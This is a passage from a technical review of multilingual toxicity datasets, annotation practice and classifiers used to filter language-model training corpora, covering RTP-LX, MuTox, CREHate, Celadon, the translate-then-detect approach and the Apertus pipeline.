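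For RTP-LX, de Wynter et al. started with 1,000 prompts, each the beginning of an English sentence from Reddit. Half were openly toxic and half had led to a toxic continuation. Professional translators who were native speakers rewrote the prompts in the other languages of the 28-language set and could replace American references with the closest local equivalent. In Haitian French, for example, George Washington became Toussaint Louverture. Nobody recorded how many prompts the translators adapted. Many references, such as Donald Trump, needed no replacement, so much of the set is still about American subjects.

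To add local material, the team collected another 50 to 100 prompts per language. Each had to contain no profanity, be hard to translate into English and relate explicitly to the culture. The team included a Thai question about a monarch's role, for example, because the answer could offend some Thai readers. These prompts were so hard to write that the team added existing datasets in Hebrew, Danish, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese.

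The Toxicity-200 word lists matched 24% of RTP-LX's toxic prompts on average, ranging from 10% in Japanese to 46% in Thai. The rate for the culture-specific prompts was about eight percentage points lower. The rule against profanity should have brought that rate close to zero, so the remaining matches probably come from ambiguous list entries or from the borrowed datasets.

Rewriting text for a language can still treat several cultures as one. *SalamahBench* (2026) notes that speakers of Egyptian, Levantine and Saudi dialects produced the Arabic part of RTP-LX, which leaves out North African dialects such as Moroccan. It also lists as a limitation that many RTP-LX prompts are conversational and implicitly toxic rather than open requests for harmful help. This is an advantage for screening a training corpus, since web pages contain far more conversation than requests to a chatbot.

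Rewritten prompts also need new labels. *XDecideBench* (2026) compares 7,400 prompts from 37 non-English versions of RTP-LX with their English originals. Three local annotators had scored each version. On the five-point toxicity scale, the median local score matched the English one for only 46% of prompts, ranging from 23% in Slovak to 58% in Brazilian Portuguese. The scores differed by at least two points for 17% of prompts. The rewriting, local norms and the annotators' individual habits could each explain the differences, but whatever the cause, copying the English scores would often have produced wrong labels.

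Local collection avoids these problems. For *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) built datasets in 15 African languages from tweets posted between 2012 and 2023. Twitter's search tool supported only two of the languages, Amharic and Tigrinya, so the team searched by keyword, account and location, and trained its own program to identify languages. Native speakers supplied hateful, abusive or controversial keywords, and social media influencers asked their followers to add more through an anonymous form.

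Even these searches returned mostly harmless tweets in some languages. The word "aboki", for instance, means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. For eight languages, annotators therefore first picked out tweets likely to be hateful or abusive from a pool, and several people then labelled these.

This method finds insults and targets that no American dataset contains, but it makes languages hard to compare, because each has its own keywords, topics and mix of labels. Only 180 of the 3,901 Twi tweets are neutral, compared with 9,410 of the 21,092 Swahili ones. A classifier trained on the Twi tweets alone could learn to flag nearly everything. The data also comes only from Twitter, whose users may not write like people elsewhere on the web.

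### How the selection of texts affects measured recall

Like most teams, Costa-jussà and colleagues searched for toxic examples instead of labelling a random sample. For 28 of MuTox's 30 languages, they looked for about 2,500 likely toxic clips per language and added random ones to reach 4,000. They first took clips that both the Toxicity-200 list and the classifier Detoxify flagged. They then added up to 1,000 that the list flagged, with at most 200 for any one entry, followed by some that Detoxify flagged.

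For languages that Detoxify does not cover, the team ran it on the English text paired with each clip, so this method was unlikely to select an insult that is lost in English.

This is why the list's recall in Polish and Finnish looked too high. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 toxic clips, 300 of them with a listed word, so the list's true recall is 30%. If the team labels half of the clips that contain a listed word but only one in twenty of the others, it will find about 150 toxic clips with a listed word and 35 without, and measure a recall of 150 out of 185, or 81%.

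A team can correct for this if it has recorded each clip's chance of selection. Dividing each count by that chance gives 150 / 0.5 = 300 and 35 / 0.05 = 700, which brings the recall estimate back to 30%. However, the estimate then depends heavily on just 35 clips, and it fails if some clips had no chance of selection.

MuTox's labels may depend on the list in a second way. Costa-jussà and colleagues gave annotators a link to the Toxicity-200 lists to help them decide faster which words might count as toxic. This could have made them more likely to accept listed words as toxic and to overlook unlisted ones, which would raise the list's precision and recall. The team did not test for this effect. It is probably smaller than the effect of selection, because the annotators rejected most of the list's matches (its precision averaged only 0.17).

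The researchers acknowledge that the selection may favour toxicity that is visible in the transcript, but argue that using several classifiers and thresholds reduces this bias. That approach cannot help with the kinds of toxicity that all of the classifiers miss.

Selecting texts with a language model has the same drawback. *ToxiREX* kept only the roughly 10% of Reddit threads that GPT-4o had classified as toxic, on the assumption that GPT-4o flags too much and would therefore miss few toxic threads. But any toxic thread that GPT-4o missed is absent from the test set, so the set will overstate GPT-4o's recall.

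### What to ask about each text

MuTox's guidelines separate the meaning of the words from their effect on the listener. Costa-jussà and colleagues explain this with the remark, mentioned earlier, that it would be a shame if something happened to someone's family. Its literal meaning is only that a misfortune would be bad, but the speaker means it as a threat, and it frightens the listener.

The guidelines define four kinds of toxicity: profanity, hate speech against groups, pornographic language, and language that bullies, threatens or silences a person. They exclude harmless slang such as "cops", hatred of things ("I hate this movie!") and vulgarity that isn't aimed at people ("school sucks!").

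Annotators first decide whether a clip is toxic. If it is, they say whether the toxicity comes from particular words, which they write down, or from an aggressive tone, a raised voice or a threat. These words can be added to a word list, though the list would still miss toxic clips for which annotators wrote down no words.

For written text, the question of where the toxicity comes from has only two possible answers left, the words and the threat. A calmly stated stereotype fits neither, so an annotator could call it hate speech but would have no good answer to choose. A team that adapts these guidelines for text should therefore add an option for demeaning claims.

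*ToxiREX* goes much further and records the claim itself. Its comments are in English, Arabic, Turkish, Spanish, German and Dutch, and concern fifteen major events, such as the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey. Annotators see the original post and a thread of usually about five comments, with one comment highlighted. They then answer questions in this order:

1. Could people see the comment as toxic, polarising or otherwise negative towards a person or group?
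2. Does it argue against the previous comment?
3. Is it toxic only because of slurs, name-calling or other inappropriate words?
4. Does it have a toxic implication? If so, what is it?
5. Whom is the implication about, does it compare them with anyone, and does it concern their situation, nature or behaviour?
6. How strongly does the author seem to believe or want this, and what would the public and experts think?

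Annotators stop early if a comment is harmless or merely rude. Before the last question, a program turns their answers into a plain sentence so that they can judge the commenter's attitude towards a specific claim.

One thread is about Ukrainian refugees who joined a Pride parade in Warsaw. A commenter asks why Ukrainians think it is acceptable to protest in a country that isn't theirs. The question contains no offensive words, but the annotators recorded that it implies the refugees are behaving worse than Polish citizens, and that the commenter believes this and dislikes it.

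Because these answers describe a claim, a team can apply its own definition of toxicity later without relabelling the comments. For example, the researchers express the "threat" class of the Implicit Hate Corpus in their own scheme as an intention to put someone in a bad situation in the future. This is useful for a multilingual corpus, where the rules may differ between countries.

However, the method takes a lot of work and does not produce high agreement. Three people per language labelled the test set of just under 3,000 comments, while GPT-4o labelled the 125,000 training comments. Fleiss' kappa for whether a comment could be toxic ranged from 0.32 in German and Dutch to 0.60 in Turkish. Experts labelled the English and Dutch comments and students labelled the others, but the experts did not agree with each other more than the students did. Kappa for whether an implication was a stereotype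 averaged 0.03, barely better than chance.

The team's later review, described in the previous section, found that many differing answers were equally defensible. But it covered only 47 English comments, and annotators had already agreed on the first four questions for all of them, so it does not explain why people disagreed about whether a comment was toxic.

### Which countries the datasets represent

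A team that wants to reuse existing labels often cannot find out who assigned them. Tonneau and colleagues surveyed 75 hate speech datasets in eight languages. English accounted for 29 of them, although its share had fallen from 100% in 2016 to 39% in 2023. When possible, they also worked out where the people who posted the tweets lived. Most of the English tweets came from the United States and the United Kingdom, most of the Spanish ones came from Chile and Spain, and Jordan dominated the Arabic ones. India, Nigeria and Pakistan were underrepresented relative to their numbers of English speakers.

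These results cover only part of the data. In the English datasets, the researchers could locate the writers of only 8% of posts, and people in some countries may be more willing to share their location than people in others. The imbalance in the Arabic and Spanish datasets was largely deliberate. For example, Jordan dominates the Arabic data because the team behind the largest Arabic dataset chose to study it.

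None of the English datasets gave the origin of both the texts and the annotators. About two-thirds of the Spanish and Arabic ones did, and those origins at least partly matched. In one well-known set of English tweets, 48% of the crowd workers were from Venezuela. Tonneau and colleagues recommend recording the country as well as the language of each text and hiring annotators from the same place.

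### The same texts judged in several countries

Two large experiments show how much an annotator's country matters. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions. Each person rated 40 English comments on a scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", and at least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments. Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the others used their own.

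Agreement was very low everywhere. Corrected for chance, it was between 0.09 and 0.14 within regions, and between 0.09 and 0.11 between people in a region and people elsewhere. North Americans agreed with one another only slightly more than with people elsewhere, and people in the region that includes China agreed with one another no more than with people elsewhere. Agreement was low partly because the researchers chose half of the comments for having divided earlier annotators, so it would be higher on ordinary comments.

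Raters from different regions disagreed most about comments that mention a religion, gender or sexual orientation. One comment blames feminism for transgender athletes and students. Most raters in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries found it offensive, while most in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian and Chinese regions did not. With as few as three raters per region, one rater can change a region's majority, so such examples are weak evidence of what Western Europeans in general think.

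Participants could also say that they did not understand a comment. People in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so for about 6% of comments, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Chinese region. This is probably because people in some regions were less willing to admit confusion and guessed instead. English speakers in Canada or Australia are unlikely to understand American comments less well than people in China do.

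CREHate had more annotators per country. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) presents this dataset of 1,580 English posts, labelled by people in Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. The researchers took 980 posts from Social Bias Frames and collected 150 from each country except the United States, using keywords that local people had suggested. Five people in each country labelled every post as hate or not hate, and the majority decided that country's label.

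The labels from all five countries matched on 56.2% of the posts. For pairs of countries, the average was 78.8%, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and the United Kingdom.

Much of the disagreement in these figures has nothing to do with countries, so they are weaker evidence of cultural difference than they appear. When the researchers repeatedly drew two random groups of five from the 25 labels for each post, ignoring nationality, the groups agreed on only 81% of posts on average. Nationality therefore lowered agreement by about two percentage points for a typical pair of countries and by seven for Singapore and South Africa. Some of that drop may reflect recruitment, because the Singaporean and American annotators each came from a different crowdsourcing platform from the rest.

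The differences still affect how particular posts are labelled. A joke that trees in Harlem serve as public transport counted as hate in every country except South Africa, where annotators may not have known that Harlem is a historically Black neighbourhood or that the joke compares its residents to monkeys. A post using a British slur for Travellers counted as hate everywhere except Australia. The researchers examined 400 posts on which countries disagreed and most often attributed the disagreement to sarcasm, followed by personal views on divisive topics.

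### Majority vote, separate labels or distributions

Most teams reduce the annotators' answers to one label by majority vote. This suits a filter, which must make a single decision about each text, and it prevents one careless answer from deciding the label. De Wynter et al. also gave all RTP-LX annotators the same written value system to consult when in doubt. The annotators' average agreement was 0.62 on weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. A shared standard like this makes languages easier to compare, but in doubtful cases it can replace the local norms the team wanted to record.

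A majority vote also discards the judgement of any group that is outnumbered. Requiring everyone to agree is worse. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) uses only the CREHate posts that were labelled hateful in all five countries, which leaves 365 of 1,580. Training a classifier on those hateful examples would leave out posts that are hateful in only some of the countries.

Separate labels for each community avoid this loss. They are the only accurate way to record the offensiveness of a word like the short form of "Pakistani", which depends on the country. A language model cannot easily produce these labels. When Lee and colleagues asked a late-2023 version of GPT-4 whether posts were hateful "in Singapore", its agreement with the Singaporean labels fell slightly, from 74.7% to 73.3%. Newer models may do better, but a team would need local labels to test this.

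The argument against separate labels is that members of a community rarely all agree. D3CODE found nearly as much disagreement within regions as between them. Davani and colleagues also cite Orlikowski and colleagues, who argued in 2023 against modelling annotators as members of groups. A filter also can't use a country's label unless the page's country is known, and the country often can't be determined from the language.

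The third option is to keep the distribution of answers, so that a post three of five people called hateful is labeled differently from one all five called hateful. Supporters regard disagreement as information about the text. Davani and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which classifiers improved when they also learned to predict disagreement, even on tasks as clear-cut as identifying parts of speech.

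A distribution of annotators' answers mixes real differences of opinion with mistakes. In the *ToxiREX* review, mistakes alone explained the differing answers for 2% to 21% of comments, depending on the question. With three annotators, a distribution is also very coarse, since the share who answer "toxic" can only be zero, a third, two-thirds or one. A share of 50% could mean that two communities completely disagree or that both are evenly split.

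The best solution is to store every individual answer with the annotator's country. A team can then calculate a majority, separate labels or a distribution, but it cannot recover individual answers from a majority label. Muhammad and colleagues do this for *AfriHate*, which includes both individual and majority labels.

### Cost and risk to annotators

Collecting enough answers takes a lot of work. CREHate required 39,500 judgements for 1,580 posts. The participants in D3CODE took a median of 13 minutes each, roughly 930 hours in total, to rate 4,554 comments in one language. Few teams could repeat this in dozens of languages. For African languages, Muhammad and colleagues could not use the common crowdsourcing platforms, which have too few speakers of those languages. Instead, they recruited and trained native speakers and put another native speaker in charge of quality for each language.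 Seven of the 15 languages had only three annotators in total.

The work can also be distressing. Lee and colleagues warned people about the content, paid more than £9 an hour and offered access to online therapy. Costa-jussà and colleagues let annotators decline the task, and the students who worked on *ToxiREX* could stop at any time.

Offensive examples can also carry legal risk in some countries. De Wynter et al. point out that criticizing the royal family can have legal consequences in Thailand. Someone there who writes an offensive example about the monarchy for a dataset may therefore be taking a legal risk. Annotators might also label mild criticism as toxic to protect themselves. A team should get local legal advice before commissioning such examples and let people skip the subject.

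Asking annotators about themselves can be dangerous too. Davani and colleagues considered it unsafe in many countries to collect information on non-binary gender, so they set recruitment quotas only for men and women and made the other options voluntary. They did not ask about sexual orientation, so nobody can check whether gay participants judged comments about gay people differently.

Keeping each annotator's individual answers can conflict with protecting their privacy. If a language has only three annotators, their country and age may be enough to identify them. A team can reduce this risk by publishing the answers under random codes and keeping the personal details private.

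### One post and two communities

One of the CREHate posts from Singapore complains that Malays act as if they were morally superior and calls this sickening. The majority of annotators in the United Kingdom labelled it as hate, and the majority in Singapore did not. Suppose that four of the five British annotators called it hate but only one of the five Singaporeans did, and that larger groups would vote in the same proportions. Each rule then gives a different result:

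| Rule | Label | What a filter would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of ten British and five Singaporean annotators | Hate (9 of 15) | Flag similar posts everywhere |
| Majority of five British and ten Singaporean annotators | Not hate (6 of 15) | Flag similar posts nowhere |
| Unanimous agreement | None | Nothing, because the team discards the post |
| Separate labels | Hate in the UK, not hate in Singapore | Flag similar posts only on British pages |
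| Distribution, with equal weight for each country | 0.5 | Give similar posts a middling score |

Under majority vote, the label depends entirely on how many people the team hired in each country. Keeping a separate label for each country avoids this. Tonneau and colleagues advise matching annotators to the origin of the text, which would favour the Singaporean label here because the post is from Singapore.

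However, Malays are a minority in Singapore, and Lee and colleagues did not compare answers across the country's ethnic groups. If the one Singaporean who called the post hate was the only Malay in the group, Singapore's label would contradict the answer of the only person the post insults. The team could discover this only if it had kept the individual answers and recorded the annotators' ethnicity with their consent.

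## How to turn labels into a filter for a whole corpus

People can label a few thousand texts in a language, but a web corpus may contain hundreds of millions. A filter therefore needs a model that learns from the labels and scores everything else.

### The end of Perspective API

Many teams used to skip the training step by sending their text to Perspective API, the scoring service that rated a Hindi obscenity as almost harmless in 2021. It was free and fast, and it covered 18 languages. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and found that 29 had used it to filter training data.

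As of early December 2026, that option is open only to teams that already have access. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs the service, accepted access requests only until February. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stay active until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool.

Depending on the service had other drawbacks. Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a public log of changes. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which a later version rescored a well-known set of prompts. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 moved the other way. Two teams that used the same threshold in different years could therefore have kept quite different text. The service also scored only the first 501 characters of each input, so a team that submitted whole web pages was in effect filtering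 them by their opening lines. The documentation did not mention this limit.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million short texts from 77 datasets, so a team could train its own classifier to imitate Perspective. But because a model produced these labels, the classifier would also copy Perspective's mistakes. According to the same review, these include missing implicit hate that depends on background knowledge.

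A team starting now can train a small classifier on top of a multilingual encoder. The team can also have a language model label a large sample and train a smaller model on those labels, or translate the corpus into English and use an English classifier.

### A small classifier on shared embeddings

An encoder is a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A multilingual encoder learns to give sentences with the same meaning similar embeddings, whatever their language, so the embedding of "Nobody wants you here" should be close to that of its Swahili translation. A classifier trained on the embeddings of labelled English sentences can then flag Swahili sentences whose embeddings are similar to those of toxic English ones.

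MuTox is the name of both the labelled speech dataset described earlier and a classifier that its developers trained on it. The classifier used an encoder called SONAR, which covers 200 languages. Its successor, OmniTOX, came out in March 2026 as part of *Omnilingual MT* and uses a newer encoder, OmniSONAR, which covers more than 1,600. OmniTOX scores a sentence in four steps:

1. OmniSONAR turns the sentence into an embedding, e, of 1,024 numbers. The developers leave the encoder unchanged throughout.
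2. A first layer combines these into 512 numbers and replaces any negative result with zero: h₁ = ReLU(W₁e + b₁).
3. A second layer reduces the 512 numbers to 128 in the same way: h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂).
4. A final step combines the 128 numbers into one and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1: score = σ(W₃h₂ + b₃).

Training only has to find the weights (W) and the constants (b). The first layer has 1,024 × 512 weights, the second 512 × 128 and the last 128. With the constants, that makes 590,593 numbers, which is tiny for a language technology model, so a modest set of labels is enough. The developers used 60,194 labelled sentences in 30 languages, and training took about five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), not counting the time to compute the embeddings. A filter also has to compute an embedding for every sentence in the corpus.

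The developers also trained two intermediate versions to find out where the improvement came from:

| Classifier | Encoder | Languages with labels | Mean AUC | Lowest and highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuTox | SONAR | 30 | 0.798 | 0.645–0.949 |
| MuTox design, new encoder | OmniSONAR | 30 | 0.854 | 0.682–0.975 |
| MuTox design, new encoder | OmniSONAR | 2 (English and Spanish) | 0.821 | 0.623–0.974 |
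| OmniTOX | OmniSONAR | 30 | 0.860 | 0.664–0.972 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the encoder. Adjusting the classifier added only 0.006 to the mean, and the lowest score fell.

The version trained on English and Spanish alone did better on average than MuTox, which had labels in all 30 languages. This is good evidence that toxicity labels transfer between languages through a shared encoder. Adding labels in the other 28 languages still raised the mean from 0.821 to 0.854 in an otherwise identical classifier. Each of those languages had only about 1,300 labels, which a few native speakers could produce.

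The scores for single languages are imprecise because, outside English and Spanish, each test set had only 137 to 245 sentences. If 30 out of 200 sentences were toxic, an AUC of 0.86 would have a margin of error of about 0.09, so small differences between languages mean little. A score of 0.66 is still a bad sign, because the classifier ranks the toxic sentence below the non-toxic one in about a third of pairs.

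Among the languages without test labels, the developers expect the encoder to be weaker in those where it had little training text. OmniTOX still returns a score for any sentence in these languages, and a team that cannot read the language cannot tell whether the score is reliable.

Using OmniTOX on a web corpus would also go beyond its intended use. The developers built it to check whether a translation is more toxic than its source, and its labelled sentences come from speech. It scores one sentence at a time, so it can miss a threat that builds up over several sentences, and a team has to choose how to combine the sentence scores to judge a whole page.

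An encoder may not preserve culture-specific offence in its embeddings. OmniSONAR's developers point out that it was not trained specifically to keep the distinctions that matter for toxicity. A slur and the polite name for the same group refer to the same people, so an encoder that is good at matching meanings could place them close together. The Persian question about the colour of the clerics' rope is even harder, because its embedding may accurately represent a question about a rope without capturing the allusion to hanging.

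Native speakers labelled the MuTox clips, so the classifier reflects some local judgement. But the dataset's developers found most of their likely toxic clips with word lists and an existing classifier, which tend to miss implicit and culture-specific offence. The mean AUC of 0.86 is therefore weak evidence that the MuTox classifier catches such offence. In a language without labels, it can catch a local insult only if the insult resembles something toxic in one of the 30 labelled languages.

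### A language model labels, and a smaller model learns

Language models can judge a text from written instructions, but running one over a whole corpus takes too long. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) used a common compromise in *Toxicity of the Commons*. They had a language model label a sample of two million texts, released as ToxicCommons, and trained a much smaller classifier, Celadon, to reproduce the labels.

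They made Celadon for Common Corpus, which Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Common Corpus*, describe as about two trillion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed material. Much of it consists of old books and newspapers that a program has converted from scanned pages, with errors. An existing classifier for modern web text did badly on these. It gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters and to words such as "fear" and "army". Arnett and colleagues therefore needed their own labels, which they produced as follows:

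1. **Define the scale.** Each text gets five scores, for bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion and ability, and for violence. A score of 0 means that the text promotes no bias or violence, even if it mentions them. A 1 means that it only implies a bias, a 2 that it states one plainly but not aggressively, and a 3 that it openly promotes hatred or calls for violence.
2. **Score a few texts by hand.** People scored 15 passages.
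3. **Choose a model and refine the instructions.** The researchers compared three models with the human scores. Claude 3 Haiku refused most often and gave too many 3s, while GPT-3.5 tended to score too low. They chose Llama 3.1, an open model that matched the human scores well.
4. **Label the sample.** Llama scored two million passages from 13 collections in nine languages, including Latin.
5. **Train the classifier.** Most passages scored zero throughout, so the researchers left many of these out and trained Celadon on 640,808 of the labelled passages. (*Common Corpus* gives the number as two million, which is the size of the whole labelled set.)

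Celadon has about 140 million parameters and a separate output for each kind of bias and for violence. To stop it from answering 0 every time, the researchers gave each score a weight that grew with the number of mistakes involving it:

weight of score i = 4 × log(1 + mistakes on i) / sum of log(1 + mistakes) over all four scores

Here a mistake is either a passage with score i that Celadon got wrong or a passage that it wrongly gave score i. The logarithm keeps one very common mistake from dominating training.

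The advantage of this method is speed. On one H100, a powerful GPU, Llama needed 3.43 hours for 100,000 passages and Celadon needed five minutes. At the same rates, a billion passages would take:

| Model | One GPU | 100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 34,300 hours (3.9 years) | 14 days |
| Celadon | 833 hours (35 days) | 8 hours |

Labelling the two million passages takes Llama about 69 hours on one GPU. With Celadon's 833 hours, the total is about 900 hours, less than 3% of what Llama would need for the whole billion. Both models are two years old and newer hardware is faster, but a small model will still need much less compute than a large one.

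### What remains of the human judgement

Very little human judgement goes into Celadon directly. People wrote the scale, scored 15 passages and chose the model whose answers they liked best. Fifteen passages are far too few to check nine languages, five categories and four scores. Even if Llama had agreed with people on all 15, its error rate could still be as high as about 20%, by the rule of thumb used earlier (three divided by the sample size). Arnett and colleagues say that they could not afford to have people verify the rest, and that using a model spared people from reading the material.

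The tests of Celadon do not fill this gap, because they compare it with Llama. Celadon's accuracy for bias about ability was 98.5% on about 133,000 held-out passages. But 97.9% of the training passages scored 0 in that category, so a classifier that always answered 0 would do almost as well. The researchers call such figures misleading and prefer a weighted accuracy that accounts for the rarer scores. Celadon's weighted accuracy ranges from about 70% to 75%.

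Errors can build up over the two stages. Suppose Llama catches 70% of the texts people would call toxic, and Celadon catches 75% of those. Celadon then catches about 53% of all the texts people would call toxic, plus any it finds that Llama missed. These figures are invented, and the real ones are unknown because nobody has compared Celadon with a large set of human labels.

The kind of error matters too, because a classifier trained on hundreds of thousands of labels can partly average out any random mistakes Llama makes, but it learns consistent mistakes as rules. This averaging may be why ToxiGen's noisy labels still improved the classifiers trained on them. Llama was very sensitive to any description of violence, even though the instructions allow for neutral ones. In Celadon's training data, 36% of passages have a violence score above zero, compared with 12% for religion and 7% or less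 for each of the other categories. Celadon has learned from these labels to treat old newspapers as full of violence. They do contain a lot of it, but much of it is probably ordinary news reporting.

This method can catch culture-specific offence if the labelling model recognises it. A team can switch to a better labelling model without making the filter slower, which is an advantage over embeddings. The small model then has to learn to recognise the offence itself, which is harder. It might learn from a few hundred examples that a particular coded phrase is hateful, but it is unlikely to recognise an allusion to an event missing from its training data. Almohaimeed and colleagues had a similar problem when BERT failed to learn from a training set made up mostly of subtle remarks.

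Another limit of ToxicCommons for this purpose is that its human scorers deliberately ignored slurs and offensive terms, to match how the model was meant to score. The researchers wanted a classifier that responds to the attitude of a text rather than to particular words, since an old newspaper may use an offensive word innocently. (In one collection, an English insult for women always referred to a dog or another animal.) In a modern corpus, a local slur in an otherwise neutral sentence may therefore get a score of 0.

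A team that uses this approach can improve it cheaply by having native speakers check a random sample of the model's labels in each language before training anything on them. This would show whether the model labels much less accurately in Polish than in English, for example. Checking 300 labels per language would mean 2,700 for the nine languages here, fewer than many of the human-labelled datasets described earlier contain.

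### Translate into English, then classify

English has more labelled data and better-tested classifiers than any other language, so a team can translate each text into English and score the translation. *Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) tested this on human-labelled comments and posts in 17 languages.

They compared translation with two kinds of classifier that work on the original text. Some had learned from the same dataset as the test comments, which is what a team gets if it collects suitable labels of its own. Others had learned from different data, sometimes in another language, which is the usual situation when a team downloads a ready-made classifier. The table gives the best AUC for each approach in some of the languages:

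| Language | Classifier trained on other data | Classifier trained on the same dataset | Translation into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | – | 0.85 |
| Portuguese | 0.69 | – | 0.79 |
| Thai | 0.57 | – | 0.67 |
| Arabic | 0.92 | – | 0.89 |
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Spanish | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Telugu | 0.43 | – | 0.49 |
| Malayalam | 0.38 | – | 0.45 |

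Translation beat the classifiers trained on other data in 13 of 16 languages. It beat those trained on the same dataset in only three of seven languages: Amharic, German (by 0.01) and Turkish. The Amharic score of 0.99 is surprisingly high because the translation model, a small version of Llama 3.1, was probably trained on little Amharic text, so the test is worth repeating before a team relies on it.

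The 13 wins make the case for translation look stronger than it is. Four of them are in Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, where both approaches scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Both also scored below 0.5 in Hindi and Hebrew. The Hindi comments and those in the four South Indian languages come from the same dataset, which has thousands of comments in each language, so bad luck cannot explain their low scores. The labels may follow a very different idea of abuse, or the test may be faulty. A filter that scores 0.49 is not usable, even if it beats one that scores 0.43. In the ten remaining languages, translation won nine times, which is still a strong result.

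Bell and colleagues also chose the best combination of translation system and classifier after seeing the test results. Translation had more combinations, and so more chances to score high by luck. But translation still scored higher in 12 of 16 languages when they used one fixed classifier, so this selection cannot explain much of its advantage.

Translation helped most in languages with a lot of web text and good translation systems. Those languages are also the most likely to have labels already, so corpus builders have less need for translation there. The researchers warn that the method could widen the gap between well-served and poorly served languages.

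Language models with safety training sometimes refuse to translate toxic text, so the classifier receives the refusal instead of a translation. Bell and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 further on translation examples, which reduced refusals in all 17 languages. In the sample of refusals that people checked, the retrained model translated every text. However, the AUC rose in only 11 languages, mostly those with plenty of text.

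The researchers also asked Llama 3.1 to judge texts directly. In six of the seven languages with the least text, this was less accurate than translating the texts into English and using an old classifier. This result applies to a small model from 2024, and current models may well do better.

Translating a whole corpus takes a lot of compute, because the translation model has to generate every document in full before the classifier can score it. A team with a billion documents could instead translate a sample, score the English versions, and use those scores as labels to train a small classifier in the original language. Filtering would then take close to the same compute as Celadon, but the labels would contain errors from the translation.

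Translation seems the riskiest of the three routes for culture-specific offence. Bell and colleagues note that slurs and taboos often have no direct equivalent in another language, though they did not measure how many are lost in translation. Perspective detected the Indian insult for journalists only when researchers spelled out the idea in English, so the result would depend on whether the translator explained the word or merely copied it. An English classifier would still miss the question about the rope, even if it were translated perfectly.

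Lee, Jung and Oh's classifiers missed most of the hate translated from other languages, which supports the same conclusion. Translation is a reasonable choice when a team has no local labels, but these results are no reason to stop collecting local labels.

### How Apertus filtered nine languages

Apertus, the multilingual model mentioned earlier, shows what happens when a team puts several of these methods together. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, describe its training corpus, which has text in 1,811 languages. They filtered nine of them for toxicity: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. The procedure had five steps:

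1. **Take existing labels.** Most came from ToxicCommons. It contains no Chinese, so for Chinese the team used comments from another dataset, SWSR, which has labels for toxicity related to sexuality.
2. **Reduce them to yes or no.** A ToxicCommons text counted as toxic if its five scores added up to more than zero.
3. **Balance the examples.** The team left out harmless texts until half of the examples in each language were toxic, then set aside 10% for validation.
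4. **Train one classifier per language.** An encoder called XLM-RoBERTa turned each document into an embedding, and a small two-layer classifier learned to score it.
5. **Remove the highest scores.** The team scored its web documents and removed the top 5% in each language.

The second step changes the meaning of the labels a great deal. Arnett and colleagues treat a text as free of toxicity if its total is at most 3 and no single score is above 2. They regard it as clearly toxic only from a total of 7, at which point they consider rewriting it. The following invented passages show the difference:

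| Passage | Scores above zero | Rule in ToxicCommons | Rule in Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper report of a battle | Violence 1 | No toxicity | Toxic |
| Travel book that hints a nation is lazy | Origin 1 | No toxicity | Toxic |
| Pamphlet that demands the expulsion of a religious minority | Religion 3, origin 3, violence 2 | Toxic | Toxic |

Hernández-Cano and colleagues chose their rule because there were too few positive examples. It keeps mild and implied bias that a stricter rule would discard, but it also lets in everything that Llama scored 1 for violence. About half of Celadon's training passages scored above zero in at least one category, and roughly seven in ten of those scored above zero for violence. If the examples for Apertus had a similar mix, its classifiers learned mainly to recognise descriptions of violence. They could then rate a page of war history as more toxic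 than a politely worded stereotype.

The age of the labelled text is another concern. Arnett and colleagues created ToxicCommons because a classifier built for the modern web did badly on old books and newspapers. Apertus uses the ToxicCommons labels to filter the modern web, although the labelled examples are mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. This filter may also do badly, because the examples contain no internet slang or newer insults. The Apertus team's description of the filter gives no precision or recall against human labels, but the team published the classifiers, so others could measure both.

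Because the 5% cut removes a fixed share, it avoids having to compare scores from nine separate classifiers, which may use the scale from 0 to 1 differently. But the share stays the same however much of the text is toxic. If 1% of the documents in a language are toxic, at least four out of five removals are mistakes, and if 10% are, the filter misses at least half of them.

Some of the corpus never went through the filter. The team exempted code, mathematics and two collections of educational English web pages, reasoning that these were already screened by their narrow subject or by a classifier for educational value. One of these collections supplied the English web text for the first stage of training, which covered five trillion of the 15 trillion tokens used to train the larger model. The exemption may be harmless, since educational pages probably contain less abuse than forums, but it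 needs testing because Stranisci and Hardmeier found that two other quality filters kept a larger share of harmful sentences than of sentences in general. The team also didn't apply the toxicity classifiers to the other 1,802 languages.

A pipeline like this is least likely to catch culture-specific offence. A classifier trained on old Polish texts scores the Polish web pages. Llama had scored those training texts, following instructions that people refined on 15 passages. Quite possibly, no Polish speaker judged any of the Polish examples. The Chinese classifier was trained on comments about sexuality, so it learned little about insults to ethnic or religious groups.

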